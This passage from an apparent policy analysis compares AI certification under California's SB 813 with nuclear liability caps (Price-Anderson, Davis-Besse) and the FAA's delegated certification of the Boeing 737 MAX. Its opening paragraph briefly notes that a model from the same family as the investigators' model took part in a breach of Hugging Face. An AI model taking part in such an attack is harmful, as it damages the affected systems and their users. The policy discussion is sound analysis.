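Independence is also expensive. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The investigators spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A certifier that couldn't afford this would depend on the developer for both access and computing power.

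### Nuclear power: a licence and a ceiling on liability

American nuclear operators must meet detailed federal safety conditions, but the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what they can owe for an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each plant and keeps inspectors on site. Congress passed the Act because private insurers would not cover the possible losses and manufacturers would not build reactors without protection. In 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065.

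| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's private insurer | $500 million per site |
| Second | Every operator of a large reactor, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5% for legal costs |
| Above both | No operator; Congress decides on any further compensation | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the first two layers total roughly $16 billion. An operator pays its share of the second layer in instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor per year.

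Critics call the cap a subsidy for risk. If an accident caused $100 billion of harm, the operator responsible would owe about $166 million for each of its reactors, the same rate as operators that had done nothing wrong. For a company with one reactor, that is less than 0.2% of the harm. The public or the taxpayer would bear everything above $16 billion.

Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated it at about $22 million per reactor a year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) revised this to about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office (2008) put it at about $600,000, or less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. The estimates differ because they depend on the odds of accidents that have almost never happened. An estimate for frontier AI would be even less reliable.

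Defenders of the Act reply that the licence requires precautions that liability does not encourage. They add that the second layer makes every operator pay for a disaster at any plant, which gives them all a reason to watch the least careful one. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. The industry's mutual insurer, which resembles the shared insurer that Trout proposed for AI, uses those grades when setting premiums.

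Removing the cap might also change less than critics expect, because a company's assets limit what it can pay. Japanese law sets no ceiling on a nuclear operator's liability. In 2016 the government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, then roughly $190 billion. The plant's owner, TEPCO, could not pay that much, so the state had to provide financing.

Operators also have a strong incentive to prevent accidents apart from liability, because an accident can destroy the plant. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. AI developers may have much less to lose this way. If a criminal uses a model to cause a disaster, the model still works, and the developer can keep selling it unless customers or the government object.

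The safety record is good, and no American accident has yet drawn on the second layer. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) examines what happened after price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. Safety did not get worse, and on some measures it improved. A likely reason is that a competing company loses revenue whenever a safety problem shuts a reactor down. But all the reactors were under the same liability cap, so neither the safety record nor the study can show whether operators would have been safer without it.

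Licensing has failed at least once in a way relevant to AI. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had wanted the plant inspected by the end of 2001 but let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency made that decision largely to limit the cost to the operator.

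American courts have also given the nuclear industry something close to a safe harbour. In the Three Mile Island litigation, a federal appeals court held that federal limits on radiation releases define an operator's duty of care, so an operator that stays within them has met its duty even if it could cheaply have released less.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Amodei has proposed testing frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests aircraft. The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules, while the manufacturer continues to pay them.

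Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. It wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the new model without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

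Several official inquiries examined the certification:

- The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly. Boeing had spread the relevant information across separate documents. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking.
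- Indonesia's accident investigators (2019) criticised the reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. They also found faults in the repair and maintenance of the Lion Air aircraft.
- A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary (2020) took a milder view. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, and it supported continued delegation with improvements.
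- The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee (2020) blamed commercial pressure, concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. It cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees with delegated powers reported possible undue pressure.
- The Transportation Department's inspector general (2021) found that Boeing's arrangements did not make these employees independent enough.

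The inquiries disagree about whether delegation itself was the problem. Flying has become much safer over the decades that the FAA has delegated work, and the agency could not easily hire enough engineers to replace the manufacturers' staff. Congress kept delegation when it changed the law in December 2020. It gave the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees do the checking, forbade manufacturers to interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

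Certification gave Boeing no safe harbour. The victims' families could still sue, and the crashes cost the company more than $20 billion. Boeing could pay, so it was not judgment-proof, and liability gave it a strong reason to avoid a crash. But liability didn't correct Boeing's mistaken assumption about how quickly pilots would react. The House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless kept assuming that airline pilots would react within four seconds.

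California's law, SB 813, addresses one of these failures by requiring a certifier to be free of control by the firm it assesses. It does less to prevent a problem like the FAA's ignorance of MCAS, because it does not oblige a developer to show a certifier everything it knows. Even an independent certifier can miss a danger that the developer leaves out of the documents.
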